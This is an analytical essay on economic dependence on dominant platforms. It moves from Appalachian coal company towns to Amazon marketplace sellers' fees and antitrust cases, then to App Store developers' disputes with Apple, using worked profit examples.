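During a strike, a family could therefore lose its wages, home and store credit in the same week. In the spring of 1920, the United Mine Workers began recruiting in Mingo County, West Virginia. Companies dismissed men who joined, and armed guards from the Baldwin-Felts Detective Agency evicted seven families from their houses in one camp. A gunfight broke out in the nearby town of Matewan as the guards waited for their train, and ten people died, seven of them Baldwin-Felts men.

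After that the companies went to court. In a test case, the Wilhelmina Coal Company argued that a miner named B. H. Young was its servant, not its tenant, and so had no right to notice. Young's lawyers replied that he paid a fixed rent every two weeks and was entitled to two weeks' notice. The judge told the jury to find for the company, and the state's highest court refused to hear an appeal. Hundreds of miners left their houses, and some families lived in tents for months.

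Companies also paid for much of the policing. In Logan County, the coal operators' association gave the sheriff $32,700 a year for 25 deputies, or about a third of a cent per ton of coal. The deputies guarded the payroll and collected rents. A commission appointed by the governor heard evidence that they also clubbed men who talked about the union and ran its organisers out of the county. State law forbade deputies to work as guards for private companies, but it set no penalty, and the governor said he had no power to stop the payments.

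Not every company used these powers. In 1923 Kay Moor's owner let strikers stay in their houses rent-free and kept the water and lights on. It could still have evicted them, as the companies in Mingo County did.

Fishback doubts that companies built towns mainly to defeat unions. Strikes happened everywhere, he argues, so every mine would have wanted company housing if that had been its purpose. But company towns appeared mostly where there were few farms or villages and mining was growing fast. He accepts that employers also wanted to prevent strikers from staying in the houses and blocking new recruits. Magnusson asked companies what they had gained from housing their workers. Only nine of their 348 answers concerned better control of labour, while 75 mentioned a better class of workman. However, employers might not have volunteered to a government investigator that they wanted control.

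Fishback may well be right about why the towns began. A company could build houses because it had no choice, and then learn during its first strike that owning them helped it against the strikers.

### What ended the towns

No study has measured how much each cause contributed to the decline of company towns, so any ranking must rest on when and where the towns disappeared. Cars and roads probably mattered most. Boyd says company towns were largely confined to isolated areas and declined as highways reached them, and Singh also thinks the car was perhaps the biggest factor. Even before 1920, Magnusson found miners in Pennsylvania who travelled six or seven miles from larger towns because they preferred not to live in company houses. At Kay Moor, 70 of the 210 men at the main mine lived outside the camp in 1923, and by the 1930s others were driving in from nearby communities.

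Before miners had cars, a miner who left the company's house or store usually had to give up the other and his job as well. A car let him leave both and keep his job. Users of personal agents would gain something similar if they could move their records to another company without changing models, or change models without losing their records.

Unions were a secondary cause of the towns' disappearance, although they may have done more for the people still living there. In 1921, when more than half of West Virginia's mine workers belonged to the union, Lane found that daily life was much the same in union and non-union mining towns. But union contracts often guaranteed a miner's right to shop where he pleased. Boal estimates that unions also reduced fatal accidents by around 30 per cent, at a time when about three in every thousand miners died at work each year.

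The Wagner Act of 1935 guaranteed most private-sector workers the right to join a union and bargain collectively. Nearly all of West Virginia's miners were soon union members, so coal companies could no longer use their houses to keep the union out, and many eventually sold them. The stores lasted longer, and in 1952 the coal industry still had about two thirds of the country's company stores.

The decline of coal employment ended many of the remaining company towns. In Gary, West Virginia, which belonged to U.S. Steel, the workforce fell by 38 per cent between 1955 and 1960. Many people moved away during the following decade, and the schools and company stores closed. They stopped depending on the company mostly because they lost their jobs.

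Of the explanations for the end of scrip, laws against paying wages in kind have the weakest support. Appalachian History attributes the end of scrip in the late 1950s to changes in state and federal law, together with economic change. But West Virginia had required companies to pay wages in lawful money since 1887. An 1891 law made it a misdemeanour to pay or advance wages in scrip that could not be exchanged for money, and treated each token as the company's promise to pay its face value in cash. Thirty years later nearly all coal companies in the state were still issuing scrip, and Lane knew of no court that had ruled on the practice. A miner who sold $10 of scrip to a saloon-keeper for $8 had a good legal argument that his employer owed him the full $10, but to get it he would have had to sue the company, which was also his landlord.

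## Independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace

Amazon's independent sellers are in one respect closer than miners to the users of a personal agent. A merchant who falls out with Amazon loses his listings but can still sell his goods elsewhere, while a miner who fell out with his company could lose his home. Amazon gave small firms warehouses near their customers, fast delivery and a national audience, which only large retailers used to have, but it also sets the price they pay for each.

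Many independent sellers have done well on Amazon's marketplace. They account for more than 60 per cent of sales in Amazon's store, according to *Update to U.S. Referral and Fulfillment by Amazon fees for 2026* (Mehta, 2025), a letter from the Amazon vice-president then in charge of seller services. *Amazon sellers face average $0.19 FBA fee rise from January 15, 2027* (Rijo, 2026) cites Amazon's figure that more than 75,000 of them sold over $1 million worth of goods in 2025, 36 per cent more than the year before. But that figure is based on sales, and sellers' income depends on what remains after Amazon's charges.

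### Six levers

The oldest charge to sellers is the referral fee, a commission on every sale. Amazon's *Standard selling fees* lists it as 15 per cent for most kinds of goods, 8 per cent for computers and 45 per cent for accessories for Amazon's own devices.

The fulfilment fee pays for Fulfillment by Amazon, a service that dates from 2006. The seller sends her stock to Amazon's warehouses, and Amazon stores, packs and delivers it and handles returns. She can ship orders herself, but the service is the usual way to get the Prime badge, which marks goods that qualify for fast delivery to Amazon's paying members. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Fulfillment by Amazon*, thinks most sellers sign up for the badge more than for the warehouse space.

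Advertising is also optional. Sellers bid for places among the search results, and each place Amazon sells pushes the unpaid results further down the page. A seller who stops bidding therefore loses ground to those who keep bidding, much as a buyer with a basic agent loses ground when the seller upgrades to a better one.

When several merchants offer the same product, Amazon shows a single page for it and picks one merchant as the default. The "Buy Box" is the part of the page where shoppers add that merchant's offer to their basket. The other offers are behind a link, which few shoppers open. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, said in a 2023 complaint that nearly 98 per cent of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box. Amazon can also leave the box empty, even when a product has only one seller. Shopping agents that read every offer might weaken Amazon's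 influence over which merchant gets the sale, if Amazon allows them on its site.

Search rank determines whether shoppers reach a product's page. Amazon's ranking formula is secret and changes often, so a seller whose sales suddenly halve may not be able to tell whether the cause is her product, her competitors or the formula.

Finally, Amazon can suspend sellers. Jack Nekhala and his partner had sold the Bed Scrunchie, a band that holds fitted sheets in place, on Amazon since 2014. Knox (2026) reports in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* that Amazon removed Nekhala and his product about two years ago without fully explaining why. A stranger then offered to restore the account for a fee, and she knew things about it that only an Amazon employee could have known. Courts have since jailed some of the employees behind this trade. Knox works for the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which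 campaigns against corporate monopolies, and he chose a striking case. Even so, the trade in bribes shows that a seller's account is hard to replace.

### What is left of $30

Suppose a woman sells 400 kitchen gadgets a month at $30 each in December 2026. Each one costs her $10 to have made and shipped to Amazon's warehouse, where it takes up a tenth of a cubic foot for a month. Her advertising spending, a tenth of the price, is a guess. She pays the average fulfilment fee, which Rijo derives from Amazon's published figures.

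| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price | $30.00 |
| Referral fee, 15% | −$4.50 |
| Fulfilment fee | −$4.86 |
| Holiday addition, 15 October to 14 January | −$0.32 |
| Fuel and logistics surcharge, 3.5% of the two lines above | −$0.18 |
| Storage at $2.40 per cubic foot | −$0.24 |
| Share of the $39.99 monthly plan | −$0.10 |
| Advertising | −$3.00 |
| **Left after Amazon's charges** | **$16.80** |
| Product and shipping to the warehouse | −$10.00 |
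| **Left for the seller** | **$6.80** |

(The holiday addition is Amazon's own average, and the storage rate comes from Nova, a company that sells accounting software to sellers.)

Amazon takes $13.20, or 44 per cent of the price. A real seller reported a similar share in an angry post on Amazon's forum. In a fortnight in March 2026, Amazon deducted $614, or 42 per cent, from his sales of $1,469 after refunds. The woman still has to pay her rent, taxes and any staff out of the $6.80.

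A small fee increase takes a larger share of her profit than of her price. Amazon will raise the fulfilment fee by an average of $0.19 on 15 January 2027, which it says is about 0.8 per cent of the average item's price. With the surcharge, the increase costs her $0.20, or 3 per cent of her profit. If she had to spend 20 per cent of the price on advertising instead of 10, her profit would fall to $3.80.

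The surcharge began in April 2026. Amazon's *Fuel and logistics-related surcharge* described it as a temporary response to higher costs and promised to keep it under review. Sellers replied that such fees are never temporary, and so far they have been right, since Amazon is keeping the surcharge at the same rate in 2027. One seller asked whether he would lose the Buy Box if he raised his prices to cover it.

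Together, the 2026 increase, the surcharge and the 2027 increase raise the average fulfilment fee from about $4.78 to $5.23, or by 9 per cent. This is not obviously monopolistic behaviour. Amazon left its US fees unchanged in 2025, so the rise averages 4 to 5 per cent a year, and Mehta points out that other big American carriers had been raising theirs by 3.9 to 5.9 per cent. But Amazon gave only 71 days' notice of the 2027 increase, compared with 92 for the 2026 one.

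### Has Amazon's share grown?

The Institute for Local Self-Reliance estimated in 2023 that Amazon was taking 45 per cent of American sellers' revenue in fees and advertising, up from 35 per cent in 2020 and 19 per cent in 2014. Marketplace Pulse, a research firm, used a sample of sellers' own accounts to estimate the share at more than 50 per cent in 2022, up from about 40 per cent five years earlier. Knox still gives the figure as around half.

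Amazon's share of sellers' revenue has risen in all the estimates, but this doesn't show that sellers are worse off. The referral fee has hardly changed in most categories. Nearly all of the growth came from delivery and advertising, and sellers who buy delivery from Amazon no longer buy it from someone else. Suppose a seller used to pay a carrier $7 to deliver a $30 item and now pays Amazon $5. Amazon's share of the seller's revenue rises by 17 percentage points, but the seller saves $2 on delivery.

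Advertising is harder to defend this way. Some of it reaches shoppers who would never have found the product, but some only buys back the position a seller held before her competitors began to advertise. Neither estimate separates these two kinds of advertising.

Sellers also pass some of the cost on to shoppers. Nova found that fees per unit rose in 2026 for more than three quarters of the sellers it studied, and six in ten raised their average price, typically by 2.7 per cent. As a share of sales, the fees barely changed. About a quarter of the sellers had higher fees without higher prices, and they were the ones who suffered. Nova's sample may not be typical, but it suggests that shoppers pay a good part of each increase.

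In August 2026 the FTC (2026) and 22 states accused Amazon of secretly inflating the prices in its advertising auctions. They put the overcharge at more than $20 billion (Law360, *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*). In November they added that Amazon had raised some advertising prices by as much as 250 per cent (Law360, *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*). Amazon replied that the FTC doesn't understand the business (Adams, 2026, *Amazon’s ad auction surcharges secretly bilked brands of billions, FTC alleges*). No court has decided who is right. Either way, bidders in this kind of auction can't see their rivals' bids, so they have no good way to check the price. Users of Meta's planned auction for computing time would have the same problem.

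### When Amazon sells the same thing

Amazon also sells products itself, and it can see which of its sellers' products are doing well. In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu studied how it uses this advantage by tracking more than 160,000 products, across 22 categories, that only independent merchants were selling in 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had begun to sell about 3 per cent of them.

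Zhu and Liu found that when Amazon began selling products that independent merchants already offered, it chose popular, well-reviewed ones and tended to avoid those that took sellers a lot of effort to build up. Merchants who now competed with Amazon were less inclined to expand on the platform afterwards than similar merchants whose products Amazon had left alone. Shoppers gained from cheaper shipping, and demand for the products increased.

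The average risk of three per cent over ten months is modest, but bestsellers face a larger one. The sellers' response looks like the hold-up problem that Klein and colleagues described. A seller who expects to lose the reward for a successful product has less reason to develop the next one. The cheaper shipping may therefore overstate how much shoppers gained, because they never see the products that sellers decide not to develop.

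Later evidence from Germany is more favorable to Amazon. Gregory Crawford and colleagues, in *Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (2022), tracked home and kitchen products on the German site from 2016 to 2021. They found mildly positive effects on shoppers and on the merchants already selling the products, which fits a growing market better than it fits Amazon taking over those merchants' sales. The two studies could easily both be right about what they measured, since they cover different countries and years, and Crawford and colleagues looked at one department while Zhu and Liu looked at many.

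Both studies are about Amazon reselling other firms' products. Amazon also owns brands, such as Amazon Basics, and could rank them higher in its search results, a practice called self-preferencing. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), by Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay, uses data from a panel of shoppers who installed a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar prices, ratings and delivery terms. The advantage was 30 to 60 per cent of the boost that a product gets from a paid advertisement.

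If advertising moved a kitchen gadget up ten places, an Amazon brand would move up three to six places without paying. Shoppers may like Amazon's brands for reasons the data did not capture, in which case a neutral formula would favour those brands too. Either way, an independent seller has to buy an advertisement to draw level with them.

### Entrepreneurs on someone else's platform

Donato Cutolo and Martin Kenney (2021), in *Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurs*, argue that merchants who sell through Amazon differ from ordinary small-business owners. A shopkeeper depends on a landlord and some suppliers, but none of them stands between her and every customer. Amazon sees each of its merchants' sales, can change the rules for all of them at once, and may also compete with them. Cutolo and Kenney put app developers and video-makers in the same category. They accept that platforms have created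 real opportunities, but they think the imbalance of power comes from how platforms work and would remain under a well-meaning owner.

A merchant becomes more dependent on Amazon as she succeeds there. Her reviews and sales history stay on Amazon, so if she moves to another marketplace, she starts again with an unknown product. If her stock is in Amazon's warehouses, Amazon charges her to send it back. Amazon also holds her money for a while after each sale, whereas a miner could draw his earnings early in scrip. Knox reports that recent changes have lengthened the wait by days or weeks, which leaves small firms short of cash for wages and supplies.

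Cutolo and Kenney describe how such entrepreneurs try to protect themselves by selling on several platforms, building direct relationships with their customers, or organising and lobbying. These strategies resemble Emerson's remedies for dependence.

Sellers have achieved a little by complaining. In 2024 Amazon introduced a fee for sellers whose stock ran low, and after protests it refunded all of the first month's charges. From February 2027 the fee will apply in fewer cases. Threatening to leave together would put more pressure on Amazon, which gets most of its sales from independent merchants. But because those merchants compete with one another, a joint boycott could break US antitrust law.

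### The penalty for lower prices elsewhere

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, and others joined later. The part of the case most relevant to bargaining power concerns sellers who charge less elsewhere.

Until 2019, Amazon's contract forbade American sellers to offer their products at lower prices elsewhere. The FTC says Amazon has also had a second way to discourage this since 2015. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that the agency's October 2026 filing describes a mechanism that disqualifies an offer from the Buy Box if Amazon finds the product at a lower price elsewhere. If that is right, Amazon gave up very little by dropping the clause from its contract.

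The woman selling the $30 gadget keeps $16.80 after Amazon's charges. Suppose a smaller marketplace takes 30 per cent for everything, including delivery. She could charge $24 there and still keep $16.80. Suppose she sells 100 gadgets a month on Amazon, and would sell 10 a month on the smaller site at $30 or 30 a month at $24.

| Price on the smaller site | Amazon's response | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
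| $30 | None | $790 |
| $24 | None | $884 |
| $24 | She loses the Buy Box and 80 of her 100 Amazon sales | $340 |

The penalty keeps her price on the smaller site at $30, which is $6 more than she would otherwise charge, so the site can't attract shoppers by charging its sellers less. In Nash's terms, the rule lowers her outside option. She can still use the other marketplace, but it is worth less to her as an alternative to Amazon because she can't turn its lower fees into lower prices. The FTC and the states estimate that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year.

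Amazon answers that the rules protect customers' trust, that sellers set their own prices, and that no shop has to promote a bad deal. This argument has some merit, since a shopper who buys a gadget for $30 and sees it the next day for $24 may well blame Amazon.

But a seller can comply by lowering her price on Amazon or by raising it elsewhere, and the effect on shoppers depends on which she does. In the example, she could get the Buy Box back by charging $24 on Amazon, but after fees she would make only about $2.30 on each gadget. The higher Amazon's fees are relative to other sites', the more likely sellers are to raise their prices elsewhere. If the FTC can show that most sellers do this, Amazon's defence will look weak.

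### Prime and the warehouse

The FTC's other main claim is that Amazon in effect forces sellers to buy its fulfilment service, because they need the Prime badge to reach its best customers. Once their stock is in Amazon's warehouses, supplying another marketplace means keeping a second stock or paying Amazon to ship those orders too. Independent warehouse firms lose business they would need to offer a cheaper service.

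Amazon replies that the service is optional and good value. It points to its programme letting sellers deliver Prime orders themselves, which it opened in 2015, closed to new sellers in 2019 and reopened in 2023. Amazon told sellers in 2020 that fewer than 16 per cent of these orders were arriving within two days. The FTC maintains that sellers generally met the requirements Amazon set, and that Amazon closed the programme because it was helping rivals.

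Germán Gutiérrez's *The Welfare Consequences of Regulating Amazon* (2021) offers some support to each side. He estimated how much shoppers and sellers value different parts of Amazon's service and simulated several reforms. Shoppers valued both Prime and the wide choice of products so highly that abolishing either would probably do more harm than good. A reform that kept both and increased competition in fulfilment could leave people better off. This reform is closer than abolishing either one to what the FTC's complaint implies.

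In an order unsealed in October 2024, Judge John Chun allowed the federal case to proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). He found the claim about fulfilment plausible on the government's version of the facts and left Amazon's business justifications to be considered at trial. The trial, which Chun will decide without a jury, has since moved from October 2026 to 29 March 2027. In the autumn, the two sides argued over whether the new date could hold, because other trials against Amazon were also being delayed, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. The date still stood at the end of November. Both sides responded to each other's final pre-trial motions on 25 November, and their replies are due on 23 December.

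A seller who lost the Buy Box on the day the FTC sued Amazon will have waited three and a half years by the time the trial begins. Amazon has been free to keep its rules in the meantime.

### What Europe changed

The European Commission got changes sooner by settling. In December 2022 it accepted legally binding promises from Amazon and closed two investigations without fining the company or finding that it had broken the law.

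Amazon promised not to use independent sellers' private data, such as their sales figures, to compete with them. It also undertook to treat all sellers equally when it picks the winner of the Buy Box, and to show a second offer beside the first if the two differ enough in price or delivery. Sellers can qualify for Prime on the same conditions whether or not they use Amazon's warehouses, and they can choose their own carrier for Prime orders. The promises about Prime and the second offer last seven years and the others five. An independent trustee monitors them, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to a tenth of its worldwide turnover if it breaks them. (The promises on the Buy Box and Prime leave out Italy, where the national authority had already imposed its own remedies and a fine of more than €1.1 billion.)

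These promises directly address several of the ways Amazon controls sellers, and they go further than anything American sellers have won. But they don't limit its fees, so Amazon can still charge a French merchant more for a sale, even though he may now have a fairer chance of winning the Buy Box.

Other European rules address some of the remaining problems. Since 2020, platforms have had to give sellers reasons for a suspension. They must also normally give 30 days' notice before permanently closing an account, which is much longer than most of the coal companies' leases gave miners. Under the Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Amazon since March 2024, the largest platforms may not prevent sellers from charging less elsewhere.

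### Does selling in several places help?

Selling elsewhere gives a merchant other income if Amazon suspends her, but it is less clear that it gets her better terms while she stays. Amazon publishes one set of fees for everyone, so a merchant who makes half her sales on Walmart's site pays the same 15 per cent as one who sells only on Amazon. No published study seems to have measured whether merchants who use several channels win concessions that others don't.

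She could sell through her own website instead, but that isn't cheap. Amazon will deliver orders from a seller's site with the Prime promise, for 3 per cent of the price plus a delivery fee, though she would still be relying on Amazon's warehouses. For a $30 gadget that weighs just under 12 ounces, the fees come to about $8.59 with the surcharge. Selling it on Amazon costs about a dollar more before advertising and storage, and out of that dollar she has to pay for card processing and for finding the customer. One founder whom Amazon quotes in its publicity says that finding a new customer costs him less than half as much on Amazon as elsewhere.

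A famous brand has better alternatives to Amazon than most independent sellers do. Nike stopped supplying Amazon directly in 2019 because it wanted to sell more through its own shops and website. It could do this because people search for Nike by name. It resumed supplying Amazon directly in 2025.

The best evidence that alternatives improve sellers' terms comes from competition between marketplaces. In December 2025, Amazon announced one of its largest fee reductions ever in Europe, an average of £0.15 or €0.17 per unit. My Amazon Guy, an agency that advises sellers, describes the cuts as a move against ultrafast-fashion retailers. The changes to clothing commissions fit that explanation. The rate fell from 8 to 5 per cent on clothes priced up to £15 and from 15 to 10 per cent on those between £15 and £20, so a merchant who sells an £18 dress now keeps 90p more. Lower delivery costs also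 contributed, and nobody has worked out how much of the reduction each cause explains. But a month later, Amazon raised its average fulfilment fee in the United States.

If competition was the main cause, Amazon cut its fees because shoppers could buy for less elsewhere. Every merchant who sold cheap clothes on Amazon's European sites got the reduction, including those who had never listed a product anywhere else.

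## App developers: Apple's App Store and Unity's fee

A merchant who dislikes Amazon's fees can reach many of the same shoppers through Walmart or her own website. Makers of iPhone apps had no such choice, because people could install apps only from Apple's App Store, which is still true in the United States. Game studios that used Unity, a software toolkit for building games, had other toolkits to choose from. When Unity announced a new fee in September 2023, its customers forced it to back down in ten days. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, has been fighting Apple's commission in court for more than six years.

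### The only shop on the phone

Developers pay Apple $99 a year to belong to its developer programme. Apple reviews each app and every update before users can install it. In June 2020 it refused a bug fix for Hey, an email app, because Hey's makers sold subscriptions only on their own website. They protested publicly and Apple approved the fix within days, but few developers could have attracted so much attention.

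*Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Smith, 2025), a federal appeals court ruling, explains Apple's commission. When someone buys digital goods inside an app, such as game coins or a subscription, the payment goes to Apple, which keeps 30 per cent and passes the rest to the developer. Apple takes no commission on physical goods, so a shoe shop with an app pays Apple only for its developer membership. Apple also takes no commission from apps funded by advertising.

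Developers could sell the same subscription for less on their websites, but Apple's "anti-steering" rule forbade them to put a link or button in the app that led there. This made the website less valuable to developers as a sales channel, because most of their customers never heard about it. The penalty that Amazon's sellers say they face for lower prices elsewhere has a similar effect on their other sales channels.

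Apple also controls the iPhone's operating system, iOS. A new version can break an app, restrict what it may do, or add a free feature that copies what the app sells. In February 2024 Apple confirmed that an update would stop websites saved to the home screen from working like apps in the European Union. These web apps were the closest thing developers had to a way around the App Store. Apple reversed the decision on 1 March, after developers objected and EU officials started asking questions.

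### Epic breaks the rules

On 13 August 2020 Epic switched on its own payment system in the iPhone version of Fortnite and offered players about 20 per cent off if they used it. Apple removed the game from the store the same day, and Epic sued.

Leaving the App Store hurt Epic less than it would have hurt almost any other developer. According to evidence at the trial, only about 7 per cent of Fortnite's revenue came from the iPhone, since most players who spent money did so on consoles. In Nash's terms, Epic had a good outside option. But it won no concession from Apple by leaving, because Apple also had little to lose when hardly anyone would give up an iPhone over one game.

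In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims, so Apple could keep other stores off the iPhone and require its own payment system for purchases inside apps. Epic had to pay damages for breaking its contract. But she found that the anti-steering rule violated California's unfair competition law by keeping users from making an informed choice, and ordered Apple to allow links and buttons. After appeals, the order took effect in January 2024.

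### What happens to $10

Apple allowed the links but charged a 27 per cent commission on anything a user bought within seven days of tapping one. According to Smith, Apple had considered two plans, one with tight restrictions on links and no commission, and another with few restrictions and a 27 per cent commission. It adopted the tight restrictions and the commission together. Apple set the rate by taking its usual 30 per cent and subtracting 3 for the cost of taking payments, although it knew that developers would pay more than 3 per cent to take payments themselves.

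Suppose a developer sells a language course for $10 a month and would pay 5 per cent to process payments on her website. The table shows what she would keep in a subscriber's first year at the rates in Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). Small developers are those in Apple's programme for businesses with sales of up to $1 million a year.

| How an American subscriber pays | Apple's rate (large / small developer) | Large developer keeps | Small developer keeps |
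|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the app | 30% / 15% | $7.00 | $8.50 |
| Through a link, January 2024 to April 2025 | 27% / 12% | $6.80 | $8.30 |
| Through a link, since May 2025 | 0% | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| Through a link, at the rates Apple wants | 15% / 5% | $8.00 | $9.00 |

Under the 2024 rules, every subscriber who used the link cost her 20 cents, and some users would have given up before subscribing. The link could appear only once in the app, nowhere near the purchase page, and could not look like a button. Users who tapped it saw a warning, which Apple's staff had discussed making "scarier". Apple had calculated how many users would have to drop out before links stopped being worthwhile for developers. Developers had won the right to use these links in court, but using them would have left them worse off. By a hearing in May 2024, only 34 of roughly 136,000 developers had applied to do so.

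On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt of her order. She barred it from charging any commission on linked purchases and from imposing most of the restrictions, and she referred the company for criminal investigation. Fortnite returned to the American App Store the following month.

The language developer could now charge $8 on her website and keep $7.60, which would leave both her and her subscribers better off than a $10 sale inside the app. If she kept the price at $10, she could lose about a quarter of her buyers at the link and still earn as much as before. If Apple took the 15 per cent it now wants, she could lose only an eighth. The actual risk is smaller because she must also offer Apple's payment system, and some buyers who give up on the link will use it.

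### Waiting for a rate

In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on all commissions went too far. Smith compared Apple's fee to Maryland's tax on the Bank of the United States, which the Supreme Court struck down two centuries ago because a power to tax can be a power to destroy. The court would allow a fee that did not make links pointless. The fee could cover the costs that links genuinely required and some compensation for the intellectual property they used directly, but nothing for security and privacy features. Apple cannot charge any fee until Gonzalez Rogers approves a rate.

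On 13 August 2026, Apple proposed rates of 15 per cent for standard apps, 10 per cent for subscription renewals and some partner programmes, and 5 per cent for small developers. It argued that a fee covering only direct costs would be zero, which would not reflect what it provides. Apple also pointed out in its filing that Epic had accepted link fees of up to 20 per cent in its settlement with Google. This is a fair reply to Epic, but a less fair one to developers who were not party to that settlement.

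The judge can't set a rate until the two companies settle what evidence Apple must hand over. AppleInsider's *Apple hands Epic less than 1% of required documents* (2026) reports that the court was also concerned about how little Apple had produced by late November. American iPhone developers pay no link commission while they wait, so they are better off than the sellers in the Amazon case, where the company can keep its rules until a trial.

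Developers could still lose this, because in June the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal. The Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) limits the appeal to one question, whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text doesn't mention the conduct. The 2021 order didn't mention commissions. The docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), schedules argument for 11 January 2027 and lists briefs from 32 states and from Spotify, Match Group and Microsoft. A decision should come by the middle of 2027. If Apple wins, developers will keep the right to link, but Indie Tooling thinks something like the 27 and 12 per cent rates could return.

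### What the Digital Markets Act changed

European developers got more from legislators than from courts. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to allow other app stores and to let developers tell users about cheaper offers. AltStore, an independent app store, opened in spring 2024. That August, Epic brought Fortnite back to European iPhones through its own store.

Apple made it expensive for developers to use another store. They first had to accept new terms, which included a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each user's first installation in a year, beyond the first million. Under the original version of those terms, the developer of a free game that had 3 million such installations and earned €0.20 from each would have taken in €600,000 and owed Apple €1 million. Apple soon exempted many smaller developers, but developers of popular free apps still had good reason to stay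 on the old terms.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for its anti-steering rules. Apple then loosened the rules. heise's *Digital Markets Act* describes Apple's plan to move every developer to a single set of terms in January 2026, but Apple didn't make the change until October, after further talks with the Commission. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* gives the new rates. The table again assumes that developers pay 5 per cent to process payments themselves, and it ignores VAT.

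| How a European subscriber pays €10 | Apple's rate (large / small developer) | Large developer keeps | Small developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's payment system | 26% / 15% | €7.40 | €8.50 |
| Another payment system inside the app | 20% / 10% | €7.50 | €8.50 |
| A link to the developer's website | 15% / 10% | €8.00 | €8.50 |
| An app from another store or the web | 5% | €9.00 | €9.00 |

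A small developer therefore gains nothing by handling payments herself unless she also leaves Apple's store, and then she pays whatever the other store charges. A large developer gains 60 cents by using a link, compared with $2.50 in the United States for now. Under the Act, developers should be able to steer customers free of charge, and Epic says Apple's terms are a deliberate violation. 150sec reports that the Commission accepted the terms anyway.

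Apple also remains involved when a developer leaves its store. It authorises the other stores, checks every app they distribute, and can stop an installed app from launching if it finds known malware. Developers must also report their sales to Apple. In August Apple relaxed the requirements for running a store, for example by letting a company qualify with an audit by a licensed accountant. The Ukrainian company MacPaw had already closed its iPhone store in February 2026, blaming complex terms that kept changing.

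The lower commissions do not seem to have helped users much so far. Analysis Group, a consultancy working for Apple, found in 2025 that developers who paid less commission in Europe had kept or raised their prices for about 90% of the products it studied. Gonzalez Rogers had called Apple's reliance on an earlier report by the same firm a sham, so this one deserves some caution. But the finding is plausible, because a developer who already sells a subscription at €10 has little reason to cut the price when her costs fall, unless a competitor cuts theirs.

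### Did anyone win by bargaining?

Apple cut its commission for small developers to 15 per cent in January 2021 without a court order. Tim Cook, then its chief executive, testified that he wanted to help small businesses during the pandemic, but said the lawsuits were also "in the back of my head". Judge Gonzalez Rogers told him the cut seemed to be a response to investigations and lawsuits, not competition.

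Amazon got better terms from Apple by negotiating. Emails that Congress published in 2020 show that in 2016 Apple offered Amazon a 15 per cent commission on new Prime Video subscriptions, when other developers paid 30 per cent in a subscriber's first year. Apple wanted Amazon's films on its television device, and Amazon could withhold them. Apple later offered similar terms to other video companies.

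| Developers' gain | What produced it |
|---|---|
| 15% for Prime Video, 2016 | Bargaining by a company Apple needed |
| 15% for small developers, 2021 | Apple's decision, under pressure from lawsuits and investigations |
| The right to link, United States, 2024 | Court order |
| Links without commission, United States, 2025 | Contempt ruling |
| Other stores, European Union, 2024 | Legislation |
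| No fee per installation, European Union, 2026 | Legislation, a fine and talks with the regulator |

Most of these gains came from outside the relationship between Apple and its developers. Epic's money and persistence mattered a great deal in the American cases, and a developer with less money could hardly have kept a lawsuit going this long.

### What the commission pays for

Apple argues that its control over apps pays for things developers and users need. *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's August filing, which calls the $99 membership "nominal" and says commissions let Apple recover and profit from its investment in tools and technology. Because Apple earns a percentage, it has a reason to build whatever helps developers sell more. An economist testifying for Apple adds that lower commissions would weaken this incentive and so harm developers too.

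The argument has some force, since developers did not have to build an operating system or find a billion customers. But only some of them pay Apple for these benefits. Jeff Johnson, a developer whom Tsai quotes, objects that a free app can earn a fortune from advertising while using the same tools, at the expense of developers who sell subscriptions. Another developer points out that the price of Apple's devices already includes the software. On the Mac, developers can sell outside Apple's store without paying Apple a commission, and Apple still makes tools for them.

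Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive when the App Store opened in 2008, said the company didn't intend to make money from it. Phil Schiller, a senior executive, later suggested in an internal email that Apple limit its profit from the store to $1 billion a year. He testified that he had only wanted to start a conversation.

Security is a better argument. People who download a banking app cannot inspect it, and they benefit if a company with a reputation to protect has done so. Apple (2026) warns that a criminal who distributes an app from a website could harm users for a long time before being caught. The American courts accepted security as a legitimate reason for Apple to keep other stores off the iPhone. They found it less convincing as a defense of Apple's restrictions on links, because Apple did not show users a similar warning when an app sent them to a website to pay for physical goods.

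Even if Apple has good reason to check apps, that does not justify a 30 per cent commission. In Europe, Apple checks apps from other stores for malware and fraud and takes 5 per cent. Its own store also provides other services, such as payment processing and help in finding customers. If developers could buy these services separately, they could decide for themselves whether they were worth the extra commission.

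### When the platform owner makes the same app

Developers also worry that the platform's owner will compete with them. Most of the good evidence comes from Android, where Google runs both the operating system and the main app store, as Apple does on the iPhone.

In *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (2019), Wen Wen and Feng Zhu studied how Android developers responded when Google seemed likely to enter their market. Developers cut innovation on the threatened apps, measured by updates, by about 5 per cent and raised prices by about 2 per cent, apparently to earn what they could from those apps while they lasted. They also moved some of their effort to new apps and to ones that Google did not threaten. Wen and Zhu note that this shift may have reduced waste, because many of the threatened apps had similar features.

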